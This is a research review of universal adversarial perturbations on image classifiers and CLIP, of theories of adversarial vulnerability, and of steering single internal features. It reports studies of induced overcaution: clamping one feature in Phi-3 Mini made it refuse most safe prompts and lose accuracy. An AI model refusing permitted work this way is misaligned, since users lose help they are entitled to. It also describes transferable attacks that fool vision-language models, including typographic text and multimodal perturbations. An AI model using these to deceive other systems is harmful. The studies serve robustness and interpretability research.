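A single perturbation can cross the decision boundaries near many images only if those boundaries have similar orientations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined this in CaffeNet. For each of many images, they computed the smallest change that flips the prediction. This change is perpendicular to the boundary, so its direction is the boundary's normal. They scaled the normals to length one, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how many directions it takes to describe the columns well. The singular values fell much faster than they do for random columns, so most normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than image space.

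The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to find the subspace. The vector fooled the network on nearly 38% of these images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and 85% for the algorithm's own perturbation.

A rough calculation shows why the subspace matters. A random vector of length 2,000 in D dimensions typically has a component of about 2,000/√D along a given normal. That is about 5 in an image space of 150,000 dimensions and 200 in a subspace of 100. The boundary is typically about 50 away, judging by the length of 20,000 that random patterns need. A vector from the subspace therefore usually moves an image far enough along the normal, but half the time it moves the image away from the boundary. If the components follow a bell curve, the vector crosses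 the boundary for about 40% of images. This is close to 38% partly by luck, because the calculation treats every boundary as flat and every normal as lying entirely within the subspace.

This experiment helps explain the fooling rate but not the common label. Two parallel boundaries can have different classes behind them, so the same push could change one image's label from wolf to husky and another's from van to truck. Images end up with the same label only if the boundaries that the push crosses, either at first or further along, lead into the same class.

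### Neural collapse

Ye and colleagues looked for an explanation in neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in a classifier's training. The representations of all training images in one class, taken just before the readout, bunch ever more closely around their class mean. In symbols, if h is an image's representation and μ_c is the mean for its class, the within-class covariance

Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

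approaches zero. Ye and colleagues reason that when images of one class have nearly the same representation, a perturbation that fools one of them should fool most of the others.

To support this, they cut the sample from 50 images per class to one. The fooling rate fell by less than one percentage point in all six convolutional networks, the older kind of classifier that scans an image with small filters. They also grouped perturbed images by predicted label and found that these groups clustered even more tightly than the classes of clean images.

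But bunching within classes cannot be the full explanation. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues built perturbations from only 32 images, with rotated and mirrored copies to prevent overfitting, and still fooled the six networks on 88% to 97% of images. The 32 images cover at most 32 of the 1,000 classes, yet the perturbations also work on the other classes. Different classes must also have something in common, and the shared boundary normals are a plausible candidate.

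Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, found the same spread to other classes, in their case unwanted. They built a perturbation from five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those five classes and by 54 on the other 95. When they changed the search to protect the other classes, accuracy fell by 49 points on the five and 17 on the rest. A perturbation tends to affect all classes unless the search prevents it, but one can design a direction that mostly affects a chosen group.

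### Finding a direction is not showing that the network uses it

All these experiments search for a perturbation and then measure its effect. A successful search proves that the direction exists, but not that the network relies on it to classify ordinary images. An image has about 150,000 pixel values, so the search may find a combination of changes that almost never occurs in photographs. The network could respond strongly to that combination because nothing in training corrected the response.

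To show that a network uses the direction, one would need to measure how much ordinary images differ along it and test whether removing those differences changes the predictions. Researchers disagree about what the perturbations contain, and a high dominance ratio could come from either a real feature of the winning class or an accident of training.

### From a small replication to newer networks

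Most of the networks above date from 2012 to 2016, and a later replication also used an old design. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, a student project, Waris Radji (2022) ran the original algorithm on VGG-11 with 1,000 images from a 20-class dataset. The perturbation fooled the network on 56% of those images, short of his 80% target. On the full validation set, it fooled the network on about 40% of images at a length of 2,000, while a random vector needed a length of 10,000 to do the same.

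Radji's label graph also has a few labels that attract many others, but the strongest links are within categories, for example between cats and dogs. That looks more like images moving to neighbouring labels than collapsing onto one. He gives no dominance ratio and uses only one perturbation for one network, so the replication is better evidence for the fooling effect than for dominance.

Vision transformers, the design that CLIP's image model uses, are a more demanding test. Ye and colleagues applied FG-UAP to three versions of DeiT, a vision transformer:

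| Network | Fooling rate | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 92.54% | 78.10% |
| DeiT-S | 83.47% | 63.79% |
| DeiT-B | 85.58% | 79.32% |

So dominance doesn't require convolutional layers. When transferred, patterns built for the convolutional networks fooled DeiT-B on only 13% to 15% of images, while DeiT-B's pattern fooled those networks on 33% to 57%.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, largely overcame this barrier for CLIP by building one pattern against many models at once. They collected 64 CLIP image models and, at each step, optimised the pattern against 16 of them, favouring those it did not yet fool well. Like FG-UAP, the search lowered the cosine similarity between an image's representations with and without the pattern. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 12. They then tested it on nine CLIP models outside the collection,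 seven of them vision transformers.

Huang and colleagues measure success as the share of normal accuracy that the pattern removes, so a drop from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The average was 75.6% over eight image collections and 63.4% on ImageNet. They also tested the same pattern on four models that describe images or answer questions about them. The loss ranged from 4% for MiniGPT-4 to 67% for BLIP2, both on questions from blind users.

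Two papers from 2026 extend such attacks to other settings. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* combines a fixed image pattern with a fixed word substitution, built without access to the model under attack. *LAMP* targets models that take several images at once, and succeeded 70% of the time against one defence. These success rates count wrong matches or wrong answers, so they don't measure whether the model makes the same error on every image.

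One result hints that a perturbation can drive many images to the same label in CLIP. To people, the patterns from Huang and colleagues look like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, but CLIP models matched them with unrelated concepts such as cheese. In Ye and colleagues' classifiers, the label given to the perturbation alone was always the most frequent label for perturbed images. If the same holds for CLIP, it should label many of the perturbed photographs as cheese. Huang and colleagues have released their patterns, so anyone could check this by finding CLIP's most frequent label before and after adding a pattern, with random patterns of the same size for comparison.

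## Whether adversarial directions are features or flaws

An adversarial direction is one along which a small push changes a network's prediction. It is a feature if the network also uses it to classify ordinary inputs, even if people cannot tell what it represents, and a flaw otherwise. Removing the direction from the inputs should lower accuracy if it is a feature, but should have little effect if it is a flaw.

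### Removing the vulnerable directions

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested this on several image classifiers. They concluded that the networks classify with the same directions that make them vulnerable. They searched for directions separately for each class, such as "frog":

1. Take every image that the network does not label "frog" and use DeepFool to move it to the nearest boundary with that class.
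2. At that boundary point, compute the Hessian of the frog score minus the score of the image's original class. The Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the boundary curves.
3. Average these matrices over all the images and compute the eigenvectors of the result. Each eigenvector is a direction in image space, and its eigenvalue measures the curvature along it.

If the boundary curves around an image along some direction, a long enough step in that direction has to cross it. If the boundary curves the same way around most images, the same step moves most of them into the frog class. Negative curvature instead leads images out of the class. A step along a flat direction runs alongside the boundary without reaching it.

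Jetley and colleagues then pushed images along single directions and plotted the class scores against the size of the push. Along the most positively curved directions, the score of the target class rose until it passed all the others. For example, a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes became a "frog". The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height, so the frog score was roughly a sum of two separate parts:

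F(x) ≈ G(x · d) + H(rest of x)

Here d is the direction, and H depends only on the image with its component along d removed. The push therefore changes the frog score by a similar amount whatever else the image shows. Jetley and colleagues use this link between directions and classes to explain dominant labels.

The curves were also roughly symmetric, so subtracting the pattern raised the frog score about as much as adding it. A push just before a linear readout cannot do this, because reversing the push reverses its effect on every logit. Jetley and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to ignore the sign of a pattern because contrast varies in photographs. For example, a classifier has to recognize both a black bird and a white bird against the same blue sky.

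They tested whether the networks need these directions by replacing each image with its projection onto a chosen set of directions and measuring accuracy without retraining. A relatively small number of the most curved directions was often enough for the network to reach its usual decisions, while the flattest directions contributed little. When only the most curved directions remained, accuracy was almost the same on training and test images, so the networks had not simply memorised patterns in the training images.

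For larger networks, they replaced the curvature calculation with a simpler method, stacking many DeepFool perturbations into a matrix and taking its singular vectors. This gave the same pattern of accuracies. They also removed fine detail from AlexNet's input by shrinking each image and enlarging it again. The table shows the results for 2,000 ImageNet images, with DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network.

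| Image width after shrinking | Accuracy | Fooling rate | Fooling rate, perturbation 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

As a defence, shrinking images to 200 pixels cuts the fooling rate by two thirds and lowers accuracy by only two points. But the attack becomes effective again when the perturbations are ten times larger, which is still only about 2% of the length of an image. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can also compute new perturbations within the detail that survives it.

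This is good evidence that the vulnerable directions, as a group, matter for classification. It is weaker evidence about any one of them, because a network could depend on most of a subspace and still respond to one direction in it by accident. Accuracy may also have dropped partly because the projected images were unlike any in the training data.

### Comparing the image with the perturbation

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) ran the image, the perturbation and their sum through the network separately, and checked whether the logits for the sum were more like those for the image or those for the perturbation.

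Their measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two lists of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. An invented example with four classes shows how it works:

| Input | Cat | Sea lion | Truck | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Perturbation | −1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Image plus perturbation | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Each row averages zero, so the correlation between two rows is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The combined input's logits have a correlation of 18 / (√20 × √18), or about 0.95, with the perturbation's logits and about 0.32 with the image's. The combined logits mostly follow the perturbation's, and the network predicts "sea lion".

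Zhang and colleagues first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those pairs, the label matched that of the photograph with the higher correlation.

They then tested a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" on VGG-19. The logits for the perturbed image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the clean image. When they added random noise instead, the logits for the noisy and clean images had a correlation of 0.91 even when the noise was fairly strong. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a universal perturbation contains the dominant features and that the image behaves like noise added to it. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated, but less strongly. Perturbations made for a single image did not dominate.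 They changed the prediction, but the logits still resembled the clean image's more than the perturbation's, which suggests that such a perturbation works only in combination with its own image.

If images act only as noise to the perturbation, an attacker should be able to build the perturbation without the network's training images. Zhang and colleagues tested this with photographs from other collections. At each step, they added the current perturbation to 32 photographs and adjusted it to raise the target class's logit, until that logit exceeded all the others by a set margin. No pixel value could change by more than 10 out of 255. Perturbations built from the Pascal VOC collection sent 47% of ImageNet test images to the target class in AlexNet and 75% in VGG-16, averaged over eight target classes. Perturbations built from ImageNet did only slightly better.

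But the search for a perturbation worked less well with white images or random noise as the background than with photographs. The image therefore doesn't act only as noise, since the search works better when the perturbation has to overcome realistic images.

The perturbations' effect on the target class also transferred poorly between networks. The sea lion pattern for VGG-16 sent 83% of images to "sea lion" in that network. In GoogLeNet it changed 41% of predictions, but only 0.02% of images became "sea lion". If the pattern contained what makes sea lions recognisable in photographs, one would expect other networks trained on the same photographs to classify the images as sea lions too. The test by Zhang and colleagues shows that the pattern controls the logits in one network. It can't show whether that network uses the pattern to recognise real sea lions, since an accidental sensitivity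 would produce the same correlations.

### What a new classifier learns from a perturbation

Training a new network on a perturbation can show whether the perturbation contains real information about a class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 and argued that classifiers rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

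In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used the test to compare universal perturbations with perturbations made for single images. Both kinds targeted a chosen class and had the same size limit. The researchers gave each training image a random label, added a perturbation toward that label, and trained a new network on the results. For example, a picture of a dog might have the label "bird" and contain a perturbation toward "bird". Since the labels were random, only the perturbations linked the images to their labels. The researchers then tested the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

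With ten classes, guessing would give 10% accuracy. Networks trained on single-image perturbations reached 74.5%, but those trained on universal perturbations reached only 23.2%. So universal perturbations do contain some information that helps to classify real photographs, but much less than single-image perturbations do. Park and colleagues also varied the number of images that each perturbation had to work on:

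| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The new network's low accuracy is probably not just the result of memorising a few repeated patterns, because accuracy already fell by 17 points when each perturbation covered only two images and there was hardly any repetition. Restricting the images to one class did not help much, as accuracy was still only 23.9%.

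By two other measures, universal perturbations look more like features. The first is what Park and colleagues call semantic locality. They cut random patches out of a perturbation and tested each separately. The patches that sent the most images to the target class were also the ones in which people could most easily recognise it, for example as the outline of a bird's head. Single-image perturbations had no recognisable regions. The second is spatial invariance. A universal perturbation still worked to some extent after the researchers shifted it horizontally or vertically, whereas a single-image perturbation did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

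These results partly support the view that adversarial directions are features, because we would not expect an accidental pattern to look like a bird or to keep working when it is moved. But requiring a perturbation to work on every image seems to select a few strong, recognisable patterns and exclude most of the subtle information that the network uses. A universal perturbation may therefore contain a real feature of the class but only a small part of what the network has learned about it.

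### Superposition

A third account attributes adversarial directions to how networks store features. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network represents more features than that by letting their directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, so the interference stays small and the network can filter it out. An attacker can instead activate many overlapping features at once.

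Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others, each with a cosine of 0.2, which is roughly what one would expect with 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions. Changing each of the 100 features by 0.05 takes a total push of length √100 × 0.05 = 0.5 and raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. A push of the same length along the target feature itself would raise it by only 0.5. The spread-out attack is twice as efficient, and to a person it would look like a faint mixture of unrelated changes.

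Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small artificial networks were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks when they had more superposition. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability in real networks comes from superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is at least a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack more of them together, which made the networks easier to attack. Conversely, training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

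Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, so they trained SAEs on versions of the network with different degrees of robustness. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust versions with less error. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, although any simplification of the representations could have the same effect. They also found that a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage from 126 to 351. A weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128, so not every attack activates many more features.

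Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived which attack should work best and compared it with the attacks that a standard search finds. In their small linear network, a matrix W_e compresses the input, and each class c has a readout vector w_c. The push of a given length that most increases the lead of class k over class j is

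δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The search found nearly the same directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had enough dimensions for every class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks transferred between networks in 98% of cases when correlations in the training data caused the networks to arrange their features alike, but in only 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

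Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the readout. For each attack, they used the readout vectors to predict how the logits would respond for all classes except the two directly involved. When the narrow layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it was 0.16. The two-dimensional networks had only 59% accuracy, but ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend in feature overlap without such a large loss of accuracy. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause vulnerability.

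The strongest evidence against a simple causal link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained an SAE on a layer, computed each feature's share p_i of the total activation, and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four equally active features give F = 4, and the number is lower if one of them dominates. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. If superposition caused vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should always lower it. Training did lower it for hard tasks and small networks, with up to 60% fewer effective features in ten-class problems. But it often raised it for easy tasks and large networks, and in two-class problems the number of features as much as doubled. Networks can evidently become more robust while packing in more features.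 Interference could still be a cause, since the arrangement of the features may matter more than their number. Gorton and Lewis likewise found that their robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. In a small artificial network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training on attacked inputs removed exactly the weak ones. At some settings, ordinary training kept all 100, so lack of space does not explain the removal. But Elimadi made the weak features 30 times fainter than the strong ones and defined them as the non-robust ones, so the result shows little about which features a real classifier would drop.

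The feature and superposition accounts are compatible. A network may use each of several features for ordinary classification, while an attack combines them in a way that no ordinary input does. In that case, the individual directions are features, and the vulnerability comes from their overlap.

### How an attractor feature differs

An ordinary adversarial direction only has to change the prediction for one input, but an attractor feature must work on many kinds of input. In the linear network of Stevinson and colleagues, the best push toward class k depends on the class j that the input starts in. A push that turns trucks into cars may do little to an image of a frog. Replacing w_j in the formula with the average of all the readout vectors gives a push that raises class k's lead over all the classes on average. Attackers who want one direction to work on every input therefore have to give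 up some efficiency on each.

An attractor direction must also change predictions to the same class. Superposition helps explain why moving along one direction disturbs many classes at once, but not why every input should end up in the same class. That depends on whether one logit rises relative to all the others for most inputs, as the frog score did along the directions Jetley and colleagues studied.

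An attractor direction need not be adversarial, so many inputs producing the same output does not prove that a network is flawed. In the network with enough dimensions for every class, attacks failed because the only way to change the prediction was to add real evidence for another class. Adding enough of this evidence for class k to every input would still make the network predict k every time, and those predictions would all be correct.

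A direction can meet the three conditions for an attractor feature without being active on natural inputs, but a feature in the fuller sense should be active on them. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit interference to fail this test, because natural inputs do not activate features in the same combinations. SAE directions such as CLIP's dragon feature are more likely to pass, because the SAE learns them from representations of ordinary inputs. But even a naturally active feature may produce a common output only at strengths far above its normal range, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does at ten times its maximum. Such a feature is real, but we learn little from the collapse about what it does in normal use.

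Ordinary objects can sometimes reproduce the effect of an adversarial attack. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) used an image generator to design patches that made a ResNet50 classifier label bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". This suggests that the network associates coloured circles with flies even in ordinary photographs. But bees and flies are similar classes, so the traffic light may only have pushed the image across a nearby boundary. To show that it acts as an attractor, one would have to paste it into pictures of unrelated things, such as trucks and teapots, and check whether the classifier labels those as flies too.

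## Steering single internal features in image and language models

A universal image perturbation changes pixels, often in a pattern people cannot interpret. Features inside a network are easier to interpret, so researchers can name one before steering with it. Experiments with such features show how often a single direction dominates a network's output and how much its effect still depends on the input.

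### How often a CLIP feature leads to one word

Joseph and colleagues trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the representations at layer 11 of CLIP's image model. The count starts at 0, so this is the last of the twelve layers. They tested each feature f as follows:

1. Run every image i through CLIP and record the probabilities of the 5,000 words in the vocabulary as a list, P_i.
2. Run the images again with the coefficient of f fixed at a value s on all patches, and record the new lists, P̃_i.
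3. Subtract the old list from the new one for each image, and combine the differences.

They combine the differences in two ways:

ΔP_f = | average over images of (P̃_i − P_i) |

S_f = | average over images of (P̃_i − P_i)² |

Each average is still a list with one entry per word, and the paper does not define the bars that turn it into a single number. But it states that a feature should have an S_f of 1/n if it spreads all the probability evenly over n words. This is true if the bars mean the sum of the entries, because n × (1/n)² = 1/n. An S_f of 1 then means that all the probability went to one word. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if its S_f is above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten equally likely words.

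Of the 12,000 features they tested at s = 150, 1,322 (11%) passed this threshold. About 100 of these, less than 1% of the sample, sent all the probability to one word, as the dragon feature does. If the sample is typical, the whole dictionary contains roughly 5,400 steerable features, including about 400 that send all the probability to one word. In CLIP's deeper layers, the steerable share is typically 10–15%.

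Most features do not lead to a single word, even at full strength. Some hardly change the probabilities, and others spread them over hundreds or thousands of words. One feature's most promoted words include "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "shell", but none of them gets all the probability. Joseph and colleagues think such a feature may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. Other features may affect the output only in combination with others, or not at all.

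S_f therefore depends on the vocabulary as well as on the feature. The dragon feature would probably score lower if the vocabulary contained several close synonyms of "dragon", because they would share the probability. A feature with a low S_f can also still produce the same top prediction on every image. If a feature gave "sand" a probability of 4% on every image and every other word less, its S_f would be at most about 0.04, well below the threshold, but the top prediction would always be "sand".

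### Features compared with neurons

Joseph and colleagues also steered single neurons, the individual coordinates of the representation. They sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons. Steering the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the neurons.

However, a quarter of the neurons is only 192, compared with about 12,000 features. That is one word for every four neurons and one for every 22 features. This comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the more features one tests, the more often they repeat words that others have already reached. Still, the SAE's advantage seems to come mainly from the size of its dictionary. Joseph and colleagues also found similar proportions of steerable components among features and neurons.

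If steering single neurons concentrates the probability on a few words about as often as steering SAE features does, it is less clear that SAE features are special. Steering a neuron means pushing along one axis of the activation space, and nobody chose these axes for their meaning, so random directions might have the same effect. But training can give individual axes unusual roles, so neurons cannot replace random directions as a control.

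### When images go to different words

S_f squares each image's changes before averaging them, which hides differences in how the images' values change. Here is an example that uses the paper's formula but is not from the paper. Suppose two images start with their probability spread so thinly over the vocabulary that we can treat each starting value as zero. One feature sends both images to "dragon". Another sends the first image to "dragon" and the second to "carrot".

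| | Both to "dragon" | One to "dragon", one to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared change for "dragon" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average squared change for "carrot" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of these (S_f) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum if we average first and then square | 1 | 0.5 |

Both features get a perfect S_f of 1, although only one of them sends both images to the same output, "dragon". Averaging the changes across images before squaring them distinguishes the two features. The feature that sends one image to "dragon" and the other to "carrot" has an average change of 0.5 for each word, and the squares of these add up to 0.5, while the feature that sends both images to "dragon" still scores 1.

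If we call the alternative score A_f, then S_f − A_f is the variance of the changes across images, summed over all words. The ratio A_f / S_f is therefore the share of the effect that the images have in common. If 1,000 images each went to a different word, S_f would still be 1, but A_f would be 0.001. ΔP_f also averages first, but it doesn't solve the problem if its bars mean a sum of absolute values, because 0.5 + 0.5 is again 1. We would have to look at its largest entry instead.

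The distinction probably matters little for the 100 perfect features, because at s = 150 normalisation should already give all images nearly the same probabilities. Outputs are more likely to differ between images at lower strengths and in earlier layers.

Joseph and colleagues point out another gap in S_f, which is that it ignores meaning. A feature that splits the probability between "carrot" and "organization" scores the same as one that splits it between two words for the same thing. They propose a supplementary score:

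D_f = sum over words v of P(v | f) · |v − μ|

Here v is a word's vector, P(v | f) is the probability that steering gives the word, and μ is the average of all word vectors. Joseph and colleagues justify the score for the case where the word vectors have length one and are spread evenly in all directions, so that μ is close to zero. But then every distance |v − μ| is close to 1, so D_f is close to 1 whichever words the feature promotes. As with S_f, it would help to average the word vectors first, weighted by probability, and then take the length of the result. That length would be 1 for a single word, about 0.95 for an even split between two words with a cosine of 0.8, and about 0.71 for an even split between two unrelated words at right angles. Joseph and colleagues still report that D_f is higher for features that look coherent to people, which is possible because real word vectors are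 not spread evenly.

### Removing features instead of adding them

Joseph and colleagues also set features to zero to test whether CLIP relies on them when it is not being steered. One test covers typographic attacks, which exploit CLIP's tendency to read text in images. If someone writes "tiger" on a photograph, CLIP may label it a tiger whatever it shows. The written word acts much like a universal perturbation, except that it is plainly visible.

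They looked for features that were more active on images with writing than on the same images without it, then added other features with similar directions, for a total of 495, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting all of them to zero raised accuracy on three collections of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 percentage points. So CLIP uses these features when it misreads an image. But the experiment removed hundreds of features together, so it doesn't show that any single one could cause the wrong label.

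### Rescaling weights along a feature

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses SAE features to edit the network's weights permanently. His main experiments use ResNet-18, an image classifier, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. He trained the SAE on the representation just before the readout. If x_j is coordinate j of an image's representation, w_ij is its weight for class i, and c_j is the feature direction's component along that coordinate, the edited weight is

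w'_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 ± α|c_j|)

The plus sign strengthens the feature and the minus sign suppresses it. Unlike the usual kind of steering, this edit has an effect that depends on the image. Adding the feature's direction to the representation changes the logit of class i by the same amount for all images. Strengthening the weights instead raises it by αR_i(x), where

R_i(x) = sum over j of |c_j| w_ij x_j

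For example, a "golf ball" class could have weights (1, 0.5, −1), and a feature could have direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). The table compares two invented images at α = 1.

| | Logit before | After adding the direction | After strengthening the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball, x = (4, 2, 2) | 3 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Other image, x = (0, 0, 2) | −2 | −0.9 | −2 |

Adding the direction makes both images look more like golf balls. Strengthening the weights has no effect on the second image, which has no component along the coordinates the feature uses. Rescaling them would not force all images into one class even at unlimited strength, because the logits would grow in proportion to R_i(x), and the class with the largest R_i can differ from image to image. The collapse result for added vectors therefore does not apply.

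Flovik first tried the edit on a picture of a church and a golf ball, which the network had labelled "church". Either suppressing the church feature or strengthening the golf ball feature changed the label to "golf ball". On the whole test set, suppressing the church feature lowered accuracy on churches to nearly zero, and strengthening the golf ball feature kept accuracy on golf balls near 100%. Neither edit had much effect on the other classes. Suppressing class features in a vision transformer gave similar results. Results on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, were also similar, but the side effects were larger because classes shared more features.

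To measure how much a class depends on a feature, Flovik computes the suppression strength at which the class's logit reaches zero, leaving out its constant term. As long as no weight has hit zero, suppression lowers the logit z_i in a straight line, from z_i to z_i − αR_i(x). The critical strength is therefore

α_crit ≈ z_i / R_i(x)

For the invented golf ball image, R_i is 3.8, so the threshold is 3 / 3.8, or about 0.79. A low threshold means that the image contains little other evidence for the class. The formula stops being exact once α exceeds 1/|c_j| for some coordinate, because that coordinate's weight cannot fall below zero, so Flovik also computes the threshold numerically. The prediction does not necessarily change at the threshold, because it also depends on the logits of the other classes, which the edit rescales too.

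Flovik also used the same features for ordinary steering and could remove a class with little effect on the others, so these results don't show that added vectors always have wide side effects. The two methods should differ most when researchers greatly strengthen a feature, as Joseph and colleagues did in CLIP.

### From one topic to one answer in language models

The best-known example of feature steering in a language model is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic clamped in 2024. Replies about the bridge share a subject but can differ in wording, as with CLIP's apache feature, so they are harder to score than replies to questions with fixed answers. We also can't tell from the demonstration what share of prompts would lead to the bridge.

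In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it a yes/no question about each of 80 objects: would the model find it in the desert? They computed a direction from each model's own answers by subtracting the average for the "no" objects from the average for the "yes" objects at the final layer. They computed further directions from a question about the ocean, a riddle about a man called Bob who rode a desert animal in Egypt, and a question about whether a prompt is a prompt injection, which is text that tries to hijack a model with hidden instructions.

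They then asked the questions about 12 neutral items, such as a piano and a calendar, while adding the matching direction at the final layer, scaled to 0.3 or 1.0 times the length of the representation. The table gives the number of "yes" answers out of 12. Without steering, Gemma answered "yes" to the desert question for one item.

| Direction | Llama, 0.3 | Llama, 1.0 | Gemma, 0.3 | Gemma, 1.0 |
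|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 2 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Ocean | 0 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Bob | 2 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the right strength (1.0 for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma), each of the three concept directions changed 11 or 12 answers to "yes", but the prompt injection direction changed none. LeVi and colleagues suggest that the models more robustly classify a word like "piano" as not an attack.

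LeVi and colleagues also tested vectors that contain only the average effect of putting the question in front of an item, whatever the answer. These changed at most two answers at the same relative strengths, so a push of this size is not enough by itself to produce "yes". This suggests that the concept directions are special, though they did not test random directions.

The same vectors may explain the prompt injection result. LeVi and colleagues measured how closely adding such a vector reproduces the effect of asking the question. They divided the remaining error by the error without steering, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no improvement. This ratio was 0.90 to 0.97 for prompt injection and 0.59 to 0.83 for the concept questions. They conclude that a low error predicts which judgements one can steer. But this conclusion rests on four questions and two models, and they measured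 the error with different vectors from the ones that changed the answers.

At full strength, Gemma also gave replies that were neither "yes" nor "no", for seven items with the Bob direction and for all 12 with the prompt injection direction. Those replies may have collapsed onto some other output, which a count of "yes" answers would miss.

The experiment only partly meets the conditions for an attractor feature. Nearly all the items started with the answer "no", so the outputs agreed as much before steering as after it. The changes to "yes" could also reflect a general preference for that answer rather than an effect specific to deserts or oceans. Six of the 12 items, including the violin and the calendar, were also among the 80 objects used to compute the concept directions. In free writing about neutral items, steering introduced the target concept in at most two of 12 cases.

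### Amplifying refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model, refuse more harmful requests by steering single sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and found fewer than 100 that were active on at least two words or word pieces. They then clamped candidate features at 12 and counted refusals on 250 other prompts. Several features raised the refusal rate, and feature 22373 in the sixth layer raised it most consistently.

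The table shows the results of clamping this feature at 10 and at 12. Wild Guard and XSTest are collections of prompts for testing refusal. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
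| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy, TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At 12, the model refused nearly all of WildGuard's unsafe prompts and most of its safe ones. Many of the safe prompts resemble unsafe ones and may start close to the boundary between answering and refusing, so refusal may not be a common output for a wider range of prompts. XSTest, for example, includes a harmless question about how to kill a Python process.

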